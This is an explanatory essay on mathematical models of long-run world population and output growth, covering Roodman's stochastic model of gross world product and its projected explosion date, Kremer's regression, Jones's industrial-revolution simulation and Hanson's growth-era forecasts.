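Here t is the year and C is 263 billion. Far from 2030, the formula closely matches the old hyperbola. Near 2030, the 32² term dominates and turns the singularity into a peak of 8.23 billion people. Yakovenko justifies this by arguing that growth cannot keep accelerating once it changes society within a single human lifetime. The argument resembles Ord's point about the time a feedback loop takes, and it is a sensible reason to expect the hyperbola to fail about now. But it doesn't support a peak in 2030, which comes from the choice of formula.

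In 1996 the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed another formula that removes the infinity. In it, the yearly increase peaks at the critical date and population then levels off without falling. He put that peak at about 2007 and later moved it to 2000. Yakovenko rejects this version because the straight part of the inverse plot points to 2030. However, the figure of 8.3 billion for November 2026 is already above the maximum of Yakovenko's own curve, though he uses World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's.

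The decline after the peak is much less plausible. Because the formula is symmetrical, it predicts that population will fall as quickly as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of 75 million people a year. About 60 million people now die each year, so at that rate the population would not shrink so fast even if no more children were born.

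## How does a model with random shocks turn history into a range of dates?

The 1960 fit understated its error because it treated deviations from the curve as independent, even though they persisted from one date to the next. One way to avoid this is to model the growth between dates, starting each time from the population recorded at the earlier one, instead of fitting population to the date. A great plague then counts as a single bad interval, and the model calculates later growth from the smaller population.

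### Kremer's regression

Kremer took this route in 1993. As well as the straight-line fit between growth and population, which fixes B at 1, he ran a version that let the data choose B:

growth rate between two dates = s·y^B + δ + ε

Here y is population at the earlier date, δ is a constant, and ε is a random error with mean zero and fixed variance. For the population series up to 1960, just before the worldwide fall in fertility, the estimate of B was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. A value of 1 is about two standard errors lower, so the estimate is only just compatible with the 1960 curve.

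Roodman objects to the error term. Suppose the equation is right for five-year steps. Growth over ten years then consists of two steps, and the shock in the first changes the population at the start of the second. If B is above zero, that also changes the expected growth rate in the second step.

A hypothetical economy starts at size 1. Its growth rate each period is 50% times its size, plus or minus a random shock of 30 percentage points. A good first period takes it to 1.8, which raises its expected growth in the next period to 90%. A bad first period takes it to 1.2, with expected growth of 60%. Two good periods give a size of 3.96 and two bad ones give 1.56. If expected growth had stayed at 50%, the same shocks would have given 3.24 and 1.44, a narrower range.

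If an equation has a simple error over five years, its error over ten years is more complicated. Kremer's regression uses the simple error for both, and even for gaps of centuries and millennia. Evenly spaced data would not solve this, because shocks also occur inside each interval. Roodman thinks the regression therefore probably makes extreme outcomes look rarer than they are.

### Adding shocks to the growth equation

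His own model begins with the equation from the first section and adds depreciation:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) + δ·y

When δ is negative, the economy loses a fixed percentage of its productive capacity every year. If the economy is smaller than (−δ/s)^(1/B), this loss exceeds the growth term and the economy shrinks towards zero. Above that threshold, the growth term is larger than the loss, and the economy reaches infinity at a finite date.

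The random shock comes next. Roodman writes the full model as

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The capital Y indicates that GWP is random. The term dW is a step of a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose variance after t years is t, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because the steps are infinitely small, the same equation applies over a day, a decade or a thousand years, which removes the inconsistency in Kremer's version.

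Dividing the shock term by Y gives the shock as a percentage of the economy. Over one year, this percentage shock has a standard deviation of about σ·Y^(B/2), so larger economies have larger percentage shocks. Its variance is proportional to the growth rate, s·Y^B.

Each run of this equation is one possible history. Roodman charts twenty runs that all start from actual GWP in 10,000 BCE. One reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE.

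Randomness in the model also stands in for complexity. In a separate calculation, Roodman simulates an economy with no randomness and four inputs: technology, capital, population and human capital (skills and education). When he starts population at 1 and the other inputs at 0.03117, the economy explodes around 1800. When he starts the other inputs at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, it decays. Nobody can measure the ancient world to within 0.3%, so such an economy would look random to an observer. He also shows that when an economy of this kind explodes, each input comes to follow a one-variable equation with the same exponent, which is his reason for modelling GWP alone.

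### Infinity becomes zero

An equation that sends Y to infinity is awkward to work with, so Roodman uses the same substitution that solved the equation without shocks:

X = Y^(−B)

As GWP grows, X shrinks, and infinite output becomes the point X = 0. The standard rules for calculus with random terms turn the model into

dX = (b·X + c)dt + √(2a·X)·dW

where a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −sB + σ²B(B+1)/2. If depreciation is negligible, b is close to zero and X drifts by the same amount, c, every year. When c is negative, X wanders downward until it hits zero, and that is the explosion year.

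Without shocks, c would be just −sB. The extra term is positive, so shocks make X fall more slowly on average. This happens because the substitution makes X respond more to a fall in GWP than to an equal percentage rise. With B = 0.552, a 10% rise in GWP lowers X by 5.1%, while a 10% fall raises it by 6.0%. Equally likely rises and falls therefore leave X slightly higher on average, which puts the singularity further away.

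The mathematician William Feller solved this equation for X in 1951, and financial economists later used it to model interest rates. The main advantage of this form of shock is that Feller's solution gives the exact probability distribution of X, and therefore of GWP, at any later date. Most equations of this kind have no such formula, and when growth is faster than exponential, the usual proofs do not guarantee that a solution exists.

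The model needs a separate assumption about what happens at X = 0. A path could bounce off zero, bringing GWP back down from infinity, or it could stay at zero. Roodman fits both versions to the data and finds that the one in which explosions are permanent fits better.

### Fitting the model

Roodman estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood. Given that GWP was $397 billion in 1700, any choice of s, B, δ and σ implies a probability distribution for GWP in 1820, which determines how likely the recorded value of $741 billion is. Roodman repeats this for each pair of neighbouring observations, combines the results and searches for the parameters that make the whole recorded sequence most likely. The method can handle uneven gaps between observations, such as the 5,000 years between the first two and the nine years between the last two.

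These are the estimates from his preferred sample, which runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and has one observation per decade after 1950.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Scale effect, B | 0.552 | 0.049 |
| Growth coefficient, s | 0.000147 | 0.000058 |
| Depreciation, δ | −0.000034 | 0.000127 |
| Shock size, σ | 0.0046 | 0.0009 |
| Median explosion year, starting from 2019 | 2047 | 8 |

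B is about eleven standard errors above zero. Roodman also tests a version with s = 0, in which growth is exponential apart from the shocks. The test statistic is 61.7, and any value above 3.8 would normally be enough to reject that version.

The estimated depreciation rate is only 0.003% a year, with a standard error almost four times as large. Buildings and skills wear out much faster than that, but Roodman suggests that such a low rate makes sense if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run. Depreciation at this rate delays the median date projected from 2019 by only about three days.

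He also uses B to estimate whether existing technology makes further innovation easier or harder. If the other inputs have constant returns to scale and technology raises the productivity of all of them equally, the measure is 2B − 1/(2B), with positive values meaning easier. The preferred fit gives 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18, so over twelve thousand years ideas became neither clearly easier nor clearly harder to find. But when he adapts a method by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues to American data for 1930 to 2015, he gets about −3, which means much harder. By the same formula, −3 implies a B of about 0.15. That still produces a singularity, but starting from the world's 2019 growth rate, it would be about 230 years away.

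### A test on simulated histories

Roodman checks the method on artificial data for which he knows the right answer. He runs his model forward from $1.6 billion in steps of a tenth of a year, with B set at 0.552, until GWP reaches $100 trillion or 25,000 years have passed. From each history he keeps 36 observations, spaced like the real ones, and estimates B both by maximum likelihood and by Kremer's method. He does this 10,000 times. (A footnote says 1,000, but the published p-values fit only the larger number.)

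Maximum likelihood has no detectable bias, and Kremer's method is too high by only 0.019 on average. But Kremer's estimates vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.136 compared with 0.05 for maximum likelihood, so his method would need about seven times as much data to be equally precise. The 0.05 also matches the standard error from the real data, which is reassuring about the published figure.

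Roodman acknowledges that, in theory, maximum likelihood is guaranteed to perform best when the data come from the model it assumes. The test therefore measures how much precision the method gains if his equation is right, but not whether the equation is right.

When Roodman fits his model to population, B is 0.56, about half the 1.03 that Kremer found in another version of his regression. A bias of 0.019 is far too small to explain this gap. Differences in the data probably account for much of it, because the two samples start and end at different dates and only Roodman's includes the slow population growth since 1990. The rest may arise because real population history departs from the model in ways that affect the two methods differently.

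### The distribution of the explosion year

Since depreciation hardly matters from 2019 onward, we can set b to zero. Roodman's solution then gives the probability that X has reached zero within t years:

P(T ≤ t) = P(G > X₀/(a·t))

T is the time left until the explosion and X₀ is the starting value of X. G is a random number from a gamma distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve that covers only positive numbers. A single parameter, the shape, determines this distribution and is also its mean. Here the shape is −ν, where ν = c/a − 1, and the preferred fit has ν = −23.78. Rearranging the formula gives the time left directly:

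T = X₀/(a·G)

The estimates above imply that a is about 0.00000318 and c is about −0.0000723. GWP of $73.6 trillion in 2019 gives X₀ = 0.00207, so X₀/a is 651. The time left is 651 years divided by a random number that is usually near 24.

The average of 1/G is 1/(−ν − 1), which makes the mean time left

X₀/|c| ≈ 28.6 years.

X falls by |c| a year on average, whatever its level, so it takes an average of X₀/|c| years to fall from X₀ to zero. The table compares this average with other points of the distribution.

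| | Years after 2019 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 25.4 | 2044 |
| 5th percentile | 20.1 | 2039 |
| Median | 27.8 | 2047 |
| Mean | 28.6 | 2048 |
| 95th percentile | 39.8 | 2059 |

The median agrees with the published 2047. Shocks delay the central date by only two or three years, and their main effect is to replace a single date with a 90% range of about two decades. The range extends from 8 years before the median to 12 years after it. Under these parameters, the chance that the explosion has happened is 8% by 2040, 37% by 2045, 70% by 2050 and 96% by 2060.

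The simple rule about doubling times still holds with random shocks. GWP doubles when X falls to 2^(−B) of its present value, and at an average fall of |c| a year, the first doubling after 2019 takes 9.1 years. The mean time left before the singularity is 3.15 times as long, exactly the multiple for the next doubling in the equation without shocks, because shocks lengthen both times in the same proportion.

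The standard deviation of T divided by its mean is 1/√(−ν − 2), or 21%, at any level of GWP. From 2019, the standard deviation is about 6 years. If the economy were small enough for the mean wait to be 1,000 years, the standard deviation would be about 214 years. Each doubling of GWP reduces both the mean and the standard deviation to 68% of their previous values, so the range narrows as the date approaches, even without new information about s or B.

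### Two kinds of uncertainty

Those 6 years come from process randomness. The median's standard error of 8 years comes from parameter uncertainty, and measures how far the true median might be from 2047.

In his plain-language account, Roodman gives the date as 2047, with a 95% confidence range of ±16 years. The 16 years is twice the standard error, so 2031 to 2063 is a range for the median explosion date. A reader could easily mistake it for the range in which the explosion has a 95% chance of falling, which would have to be wider because it must also include the effect of the random shocks.

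To combine random shocks with parameter uncertainty, Roodman simulates 10,000 futures from 2019, each with its own shocks and with parameters drawn from their estimated distribution. He charts the resulting GWP but gives no combined range for the explosion year. We can estimate one roughly. If the two sources are independent, the total standard deviation is √(6² + 8²), or 10 years. A 90% range would then run from about 2031 to 2064, roughly two-thirds wider than the range from shocks alone. Parameter uncertainty accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total variance.

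### What the shocks leave out

Roodman chose the form of the shocks for convenience. The same exponent, B, controls how both growth and the shocks rise with GWP, because Feller's solution would not apply otherwise. He warns that this inflexibility may make the model misjudge how random economic history has been, and the fitted values suggest that the error is large.

| Year | GWP | Growth rate without shocks | Standard deviation of the shock over one year |
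|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | $1.6 billion | 0.02% | 0.5 points |
| 1 CE | $78 billion | 0.16% | 1.5 points |
| 1700 | $397 billion | 0.4% | 2.4 points |
| 1950 | $5.3 trillion | 1.7% | 4.9 points |
| 2019 | $73.6 trillion | 7.1% | 10 points |

By 2019, an ordinary shock in the model changes growth by 10 percentage points in a single year. In Roodman's data, growth from 2001 to 2019 had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, even with the financial crisis included, so the modelled shocks are about seven times too large. They also grow steadily over time in the table, while the modern world economy looks more stable than the pre-industrial one, in which a bad harvest or an epidemic could do enormous damage.

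The size of the shocks determines how surprising it is that growth in 2019 was 2.9% rather than the 7.1% implied by the fit. A shortfall of about 4 points is not unusual with shocks of 10 points, but with shocks of 1.4 points it would be about three standard deviations and hard to attribute to chance.

Shrinking σ to match the annual data would not fix the model. If s and B stayed the same, the 90% range for the explosion year would be less than three years wide, which is far too narrow. The problem is that the model's shocks are independent over time, so given the current level of GWP, its earlier path doesn't affect what comes next. Real economies have good and bad spells that last for decades. The model can produce such spells only if individual shocks are large, which is probably part of the reason σ is so high. The pattern of the model's errors suggests that real shocks are correlated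 over time.

The lack of memory also explains why a projection from 2019 begins with growth back at 7.1%. If slow spells tend to persist, the central date should be later than 2047.

The model also leaves out sudden catastrophes, because a Wiener process moves continuously and so GWP can't drop by half overnight. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinity possible without making it inevitable, but in the fitted model the probability of never exploding, starting from 2019, is about 1 in 10^69. To avoid exploding, GWP would have to drift down roughly a millionfold, to the $69 million or so at which depreciation outweighs growth. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end growth much more directly, and he mentions both as possible shocks in his introduction. The tiny probability follows from this type of random walk and doesn't measure how safe civilisation is.

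### The debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

Most of the public argument about the model has taken place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people work on long-run forecasting. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, concluded that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than this kind of model suggests. In the discussion that followed, he said that economic history looks complex and varied, and that he would be very surprised if one variable, a noise term and a few stable parameters could describe ten thousand years of it.

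Roodman's answers appear in *All of David Roodman's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts. He agreed that the feeling was understandable but thought it useful to challenge it, since forecasts tend to improve when people compare their detailed knowledge of a case with a cruder statistical view. He also defended the formal methods. Anyone can draw a curve through the data and call the differences noise, so unless the analyst says in advance what the noise should look like, there is no way to say that one model fits better than another. He conceded that the data are so bad that it isn't obvious whether "fancy math gives us more insight than hand-wavy verbal debate".

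Another participant raised a more damaging objection to the dates. Treating history as noise assumes that its accidents average out in the way the noise term specifies. If contingent events are connected, so that one change in institutions or technology leads to several others, they may not average out that way, and the simulated probabilities for the singularity date cannot be trusted. The participant believed that Roodman agreed. The sizes of the shocks in the table above support this objection.

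Older fits of the simple model had no credible error range, and they didn't state their assumptions about chance precisely enough for anyone to find flaws in them. The mismatch in annual volatility is visible only because Roodman wrote down a complete model. One reader of the plain-language account thought the work fixed a small inconsistency in how people estimate the simple model and gave no new insight into whether an explosion is coming. That is fair for the central date, because the equation without shocks already gives 2044.

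Garfinkel and Roodman also disagreed about the purpose of such a fit. Garfinkel distinguishes testing a theory of why growth accelerated from extrapolating a trend. He argues that the test depends almost entirely on the centuries before industrialization, while extrapolation gives no reason to leave out recent data. Roodman replied that the two are intertwined because a theory usually implies a mathematical model, though a model is less likely to imply a theory. Garfinkel's distinction seems more useful for estimating the explosion year. A fit could extrapolate well and still be wrong about the cause, but there would then be less reason to trust it once conditions change, as they did for the population curve.

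In the same exchange, Roodman also pointed out that because the model gives some chance of infinite output, giving it even a little weight in a conventional forecast makes the expected value of future output infinite. The arithmetic is correct, but it holds however small the chance is. On his preferred parameters, the probability of an explosion within one year of 2019 was less than 1 in 10^190, which was still enough to make expected GWP for 2020 infinite. Any upper limit on output, however high, would make the expected value finite, and such a small probability would then add almost nothing to it.

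## When would such a model have expected the Industrial Revolution?

Roodman's equation covers both Sumerian farming and Victorian railways, and nothing in it corresponds to a separate industrial revolution. To ask when the model would have predicted one, we first have to choose a point on the curve to count as the takeoff.

### Choosing a takeoff date

One simple way to date the Industrial Revolution is by the year in which growth passes a threshold. Without shocks, the singularity comes 1/(B·g) years after growth reaches g, so each threshold falls a fixed number of years before the singularity. The table gives these intervals for B = 0.55. It also shows the GWP at which the preferred fit produces each growth rate, and when the real economy reached that GWP, interpolating between the dates in Roodman's series.

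| Growth per year | Years before singularity | GWP needed in the fitted equation | Year real GWP reached that level | First period in which real growth averaged this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,800 | $34 billion | 700 BCE | 1000–500 BCE |
| 0.5% | 360 | $600 billion | 1780 | 1700–1820 |
| 1% | 180 | $2.1 trillion | 1900 | 1870–1913 |
| 2% | 90 | $7.4 trillion | 1957 | 1870–1913 |

A growth threshold of 0.1% is too low to be useful. The world economy's growth rate passed it in the first millennium BCE and then fell back, with no growth between 200 and 500 CE. A threshold of 0.5% works better, because no period before 1700 in the series averaged even 0.4%.

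This definition uses total output, but most of the growth between 1700 and 1820 came from population, which rose by 73% while income per head rose by 8%. Someone who thinks of the Industrial Revolution as a rise in living standards would date it later, to the nineteenth century. The equation may also be flawed. In the last two rows of the table, it puts growth of 1% and growth of 2% about 90 years apart, but actual growth averaged 0.8% a year from 1820 to 1870 and 2.1% from 1870 to 1913, so it passed both thresholds almost together.

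### The view from 10,000 BCE

When started from a GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, the preferred fit gives a median explosion year of 1527, with a standard error of 3,263 years. The takeoff, when growth reaches 0.5% a year, would come 360 years earlier, in the twelfth century. The real economy reached that rate about six centuries later, a gap of only a fifth of a standard error.

That standard error leaves out the random shocks, which alone would give the explosion year a 90% range from about 1900 BCE to 7400 CE. No single century would have much more than a 1.5% chance of containing the explosion. The real timing is therefore unsurprising for a forecast made this far ahead, but the model could not have predicted the eighteenth century, or even the right millennium.

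Nearly all of this uncertainty comes before the takeoff, so a forecast of the takeoff made in 10,000 BCE would have been as uncertain as a forecast of the singularity. Under the fitted shocks, the time output takes to grow from $600 billion to infinity has a standard deviation of under 90 years, compared with almost 3,000 years when starting from 10,000 BCE. Shocks matter more when growth is slow. At the growth rate the fit gives for 10,000 BCE, an economy that loses a tenth of its output needs about 670 years to recover it, while an economy growing at 0.5% a year needs 21.

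The median's closeness to the real date is also less impressive than it looks, because the parameters are estimated from data up to 2019, which already reflect the Industrial Revolution. The parameters, and therefore the median, also depend on which years are sampled. When Roodman includes every year since 1950 instead of one year per decade, the median from 10,000 BCE moves from 1527 to 3620, with a standard error of more than 8,000 years.

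The same caution applies to a result that Roodman emphasises in his plain-language account. He simulates 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and real GWP stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This does not show that the model fits the timing closely, because the simulated histories are so spread out that the real economy could have developed several centuries earlier or later and still stayed in the middle of the range.

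The model does much worse if we define the takeoff by living standards. When it is fitted to income per person instead of GWP, its median explosion year is 6822 BCE (standard error 1,725 years), more than 8,000 years before the actual rise in incomes. Using French incomes as a stand-in for the world's richest economies gives 6674 BCE.

Roodman had warned that the model suits income per head less well than GWP. Income stayed close to $400 for thousands of years and then rose very quickly. An equation in which income alone determines its own growth can't easily reproduce both patterns, because a feedback strong enough for the nineteenth century also makes $400 an unstable level. A model needs at least two variables to explain the long flat stretch, so that population growth can absorb the gains from technology, as in Kremer's Malthusian model. GWP partly avoids the problem because it includes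 population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, GWP grew more than 450-fold while income per head rose by less than 80%, so GWP was a far better guide to accumulated technology.

### The view from 1700

It is more informative to ask whether industrialisation would have surprised someone who knew the history just before it. Roodman has two tests of this, both of which find each recorded GWP's percentile in the distribution the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high percentile should be no more likely after another high one than after a low one.

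The first test uses parameters fitted to all the data. In the second, Roodman refits the model for each date using only earlier observations. For 1820, for example, he fits it to data through 1700 and simulates 10,000 paths from there, allowing for parameter uncertainty as well as shocks. In the table, the median forecasts and the first set of percentiles follow from the preferred parameters, and the last column gives Roodman's reported results for the second test.

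| Year | Median forecast from the previous observation | Actual GWP | Percentile, fitted to all data | Percentile, fitted to earlier data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | $650 billion | $741 billion | 65th | 95th |
| 1870 | $980 billion | $1,128 billion | 73rd | above 90th |
| 1913 | $1,520 billion | $2,767 billion | 99th | above 90th |

The two tests give different results for 1820. With parameters fitted to all the data, the model run forward from 1700 reaches the 0.5% growth level around 1804, give or take about 65 years. The real date of about 1780 is well within that range, and the percentile for 1820 is unremarkable. A forecaster in 1700 would not have had those parameters, and with only the earlier data would have considered GWP of $741 billion in 1820 unlikely, though not extraordinary.

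The second test is a fairer way to judge the model's forecasts. The first shows only that the equation can describe the early part of the Industrial Revolution once the analyst knows what came next. Even then, the equation badly underpredicts 1913, when the world economy was 80% larger than the median forecast made from 1870.

The second test is possible only for recent centuries. For dates before about 1500, the earlier observations are so few that the fitting procedure often fails to converge. Even the fit through 1700 uses only 24 data points, many with interpolated incomes.

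An event can be unsurprising in a forecast from 10,000 BCE but surprising in one from 1700 because the later forecast leaves less time for random shocks. Over nearly twelve thousand years, early shocks can move the takeoff by millennia, so almost any date would have been consistent with the earlier forecast. By 1700, the recorded level of GWP already reflects most of those shocks. Under the preferred fit, shocks after 1700 give GWP in 1820 a standard deviation of only about 30%, so a century of fast growth is much easier to notice.

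### Three high observations in a row

The 1820 result alone is weak evidence of a break. Roodman runs the second test for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, so even if the model were exactly right, there would be about an even chance that at least one observation landed at or above the 95th percentile. Three in a row above the 90th percentile are much stronger evidence, since the probability of such a run among 14 independent observations is about 1%. The run is more striking because the fits for 1870 and 1913 already included some of the faster growth.

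That 1% slightly overstates the evidence, because we calculated it after seeing the pattern. Roodman's formal test, which uses the percentiles from the preferred fit to all the data, doesn't have this problem. It rejects the hypothesis that successive percentiles are unrelated, with a p-value of 0.007, and the p-values for his other three GWP samples are 0.003 or lower. Both the high observations before 1914 and the low ones since 1960 contribute to this result.

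The preferred fit passes a second formal test, of whether the percentiles are spread evenly (p = 0.489), but Roodman cautions that 35 observations may be too few to detect a problem. Both of his samples with annual data after 1950 fail this test.

Random errors in the data do not explain the run well. If the figure for 1820 were too high, growth before 1820 would look too fast and growth after it too slow. Such errors tend to make high and low readings alternate.

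A shared bias could matter more, though it might go the other way. Standard measures of output miss many improvements in the quality and variety of goods. Brad De Long's series roughly corrects for this by quadrupling total growth between 1800 and 2000, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. The correction would probably make the nineteenth century stand out even more. Roodman omits it because goods also improved before 1800, by an amount he can't measure.

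The run of high values in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is a problem for the assumption that shocks are independent. That assumption works for a plague if growth returns to normal afterwards. But steam power, railways and factories kept raising output for generations, and the model has to treat the three high values as unrelated chance events.

The model could be repaired in at least two ways. The shocks could persist, so that one good spell makes another more likely, or the parameters could change at some point, as they would if industry were a distinct new era. Three observations are too few to show which is right. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his model isn't flexible enough to accommodate such a large and sudden change.

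### Why the event can look on trend

A much simpler check seems to give the opposite answer. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots the logarithm of GWP against the logarithm of its doubling time and finds the Industrial Revolution almost perfectly on trend. AI Impacts calls this analysis "very crude" and takes no considered view on the question. The page is mainly a short list of other work, including analyses by Roodman and Garfinkel.

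The plot and the percentile tests can both be right, because a logarithmic scale makes moderate differences look small. In Roodman's data, growth ranges from about 0.005% a year after 10,000 BCE to nearly 5% in the 1960s, a factor of about a thousand. Actual growth was 1.1 times the rate that the fitted equation gives for the middle of the period from 1700 to 1820, 1.3 times for 1820 to 1870, and 2.3 times for 1870 to 1913. Even a factor of 2.3 would move a point by only about an eighth of the graph's height. But growing 2.3 times as fast as expected for 43 years makes the economy far larger than expected.

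The plot is therefore good evidence that growth tends to rise with GWP, but poor evidence that nothing unusual happened in the nineteenth century. The distinction matters, according to AI Impacts, because if industrial growth was a highly improbable departure from the trend, then specific new technologies can sometimes change growth across the whole world economy.

François Meyer made an older claim of the same kind in 1947, when he identified upswings in human development around 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The second gap is about 42% as long as the first. If the next gap had shrunk by the same proportion, the fourth upswing would have come around 1790, only 40 years after Meyer's date. This is very close, but Meyer chose all four dates in hindsight, and different milestones would have given a different answer. Roodman describes the theory behind the dates as pseudoscientific.

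### Jones's simulation from 25,000 BCE

Models with more variables can separate living standards from population. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2001, simulates the transition starting with 3.34 million people in 25,000 BCE. People in the model divide their time between working and raising children. Some workers produce goods on a fixed amount of land, and the rest look for new ideas. The number of new ideas in each 25-year period is proportional to

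L^λ·A^φ

where L is the number of people looking for ideas and A is the stock of existing ones. Jones sets λ at 3/4, since larger groups of researchers duplicate more of one another's work, and φ at 1/2, so that past discoveries make new ones easier. As consumption rises, death rates fall, while birth rates first rise and then fall.

Whether living standards ever take off depends on whether new ideas raise output per person faster than population growth on limited land lowers it. Under Jones's main settings, they do if λ/(1 − φ) is greater than land's share of output. The first is 1.5 and the second is one-third, so the condition is easily met. If it weren't, technology would still improve forever, but the growing population would use up the gains and there would be no industrial revolution.

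Without shocks, the simulation produces thousands of years of near-stagnation, followed by a sharp rise around the right time. This isn't an independent prediction, because Jones chose values that would broadly fit the historical pattern. The simulated population is also too high throughout.

He then adds two kinds of shock. One changes the share of output that goes to inventors, which he interprets as a measure of property rights, and the other temporarily lowers productivity, as a war or famine might. He works out the sequence of shocks that makes the simulated population match the historical estimates exactly, so this match does not test the model.

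Jones concludes that some industrial revolution was inevitable, at least for a range of parameter values, but not the particular one that occurred. To show this, he reruns the simulation with the inventors' share held permanently at its nineteenth-century level. Rapid growth in living standards still arrives, but more than 300 years later.

The effect is large because the inventors' share contributes more than any other factor to the growth of idea production in the model. People produce about 110,000 times as many ideas per year in the twentieth century as in the first period. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, existing knowledge for a factor of 4 and the inventors' share for a factor of 245.

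This result calls for some caution because Jones infers the share from population figures rather than measuring it from patents or prizes. It falls from 0.9% of output in the eighteenth century to 0.4% in the nineteenth, just as industry was spreading, and then jumps to 5% in the twentieth. Jones assumes the 5% figure, although he says the results are not particularly sensitive to it. In the working paper, he calls the increase in this share the single most important factor in the transition to modern growth, but he adds "arguably" in the abstract of the published version, *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001).

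The simulated takeoff is also late. In the simulation, consumption per head grows by less than 0.1% a year in the nineteenth century and by 1.6% in the twentieth, while in Roodman's series income per head more than doubled between 1820 and 1913. The 300-year delay therefore applies to a twentieth-century takeoff and does little to explain why industry began when it did in eighteenth-century Britain.

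Still, the experiment shows that a lasting change can delay the takeoff by centuries. In Roodman's model, the takeoff date predicted from 1700 has a standard deviation of about 65 years, so a 300-year delay would be extremely unlikely. In Jones's model, one institution failing to improve is enough to cause such a delay, because the effect continues in every later period. The run of high observations up to 1913 looks more like a lasting change than a series of independent shocks.

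Whether a takeoff looks inevitable also depends on how far back the data go. Roodman's preferred fit puts the chance that growth never explodes, starting from 10,000 BCE, at about 1 in 6 billion. But when he fits the model to data going back a million years, the chance of no explosion from that earlier start is 98%.

Even an inevitable industrial revolution does not have to lead to a singularity. In Jones's simulation, growth in consumption per head peaks at just over 2.5% a year around 2125 and then gradually falls to zero. He assumes that birth and death rates both approach zero as people become very rich, so population stops growing at a little over 25 billion, and so does the supply of new researchers. He says that these predictions should not be taken seriously, and the simulated peak in population growth, in 2025, is about sixty years later than the real one. But his industrial revolution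 results from essentially the same feedback between people and ideas as Kremer's model, and falling fertility is enough to prevent that feedback from producing a singularity.

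## Would a model of separate growth eras give a different date?

The run of high nineteenth-century observations hints that industry was a distinct new era. If it was, a single equation for all of history is the wrong tool for dating the next acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides history into a few long eras, each with a constant growth rate far faster than the one before. The version he prefers, from a May 2000 revision, puts the next change of era in about 2067 or 2075, two or three decades after Roodman's median of 2047. Hanson's date also marks a different event from Roodman's, since output stays finite but starts to double every couple of weeks.

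### Hanson's eras

Hanson starts from Brad De Long's series for world product, which is the same quantity as GWP. For the time before 10,000 BCE he substitutes two newer population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. That gives him 54 data points. His simplest model adds up one exponential for each era:

Y = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

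Each D is an era's doubling time, and each A sets the size of that era's term. A slow-growing term can remain the largest for a very long time if it starts out big enough, but a faster one eventually overtakes it, and that is when the era changes.

This simple sum needs four terms to fit well, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, is hard to identify with anything. Hanson thinks it is there only because industry took over more gradually than a plain sum allows. His preferred version drops it and combines three terms with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

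C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old era's term and y is the new era's. When a = 1, the formula is the ordinary sum x + y. A larger a makes the switch between eras sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow.

| Era | Doubling time, four-term sum | Became the largest term | Doubling time, CES version | Became the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | Start of data | 224,000 years | Start of data |
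| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. In the CES formula, the growth rate is a weighted average of the two eras' rates. We can measure each switch by how long the new era's weight takes to rise from 10% to 90%, which is about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry (roughly 1806 to 2234).

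In the preferred era model, growth accelerates smoothly throughout the modern period, from about 1.1% a year in 1800 to 5% in 2000 and 7.7% in 2100. The "farming" term still makes the larger contribution in 2000, which Hanson admits makes sense only if much of the non-farming economy counts as old. The curve is heading toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, a speed the world economy has never reached.

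### Timing the next era

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next change will resemble earlier ones in how much the economy grows before it and how much growth speeds up. Because there are so few earlier eras, he adds one from biology. After the Cambrian explosion, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, about 16 times in all. This is a questionable way to get another observation, because brain size isn't economic output.

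The date depends on which past era industry is supposed to match, and on what is supposed to repeat.

| What repeats | Industry matches farming | Industry matches hunting | Industry matches brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth due to the era, four-term sum | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| Output growth due to the era, CES version | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings while the era's term is largest, CES version | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

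The unnamed era in the four-term sum would add a date of 1963, so three of the dates had passed before Hanson revised the paper, including two from his preferred model. The third row avoids a past date by counting doublings only from 2020, when the industrial term becomes the largest. This method is reasonable, but he had no independent reason to choose it over the other.

The closeness of 2067 and 2075 also makes the date look more certain than it is. On this count, hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. If era lengths follow a normal distribution, a standard 90% prediction range based on these two eras is 0.9 to 15.6 doublings for the third. At 6.3 years per doubling, that gives a date between 2026 and 2118. Even this range treats the fitted doubling time and the 2020 starting date as exact.

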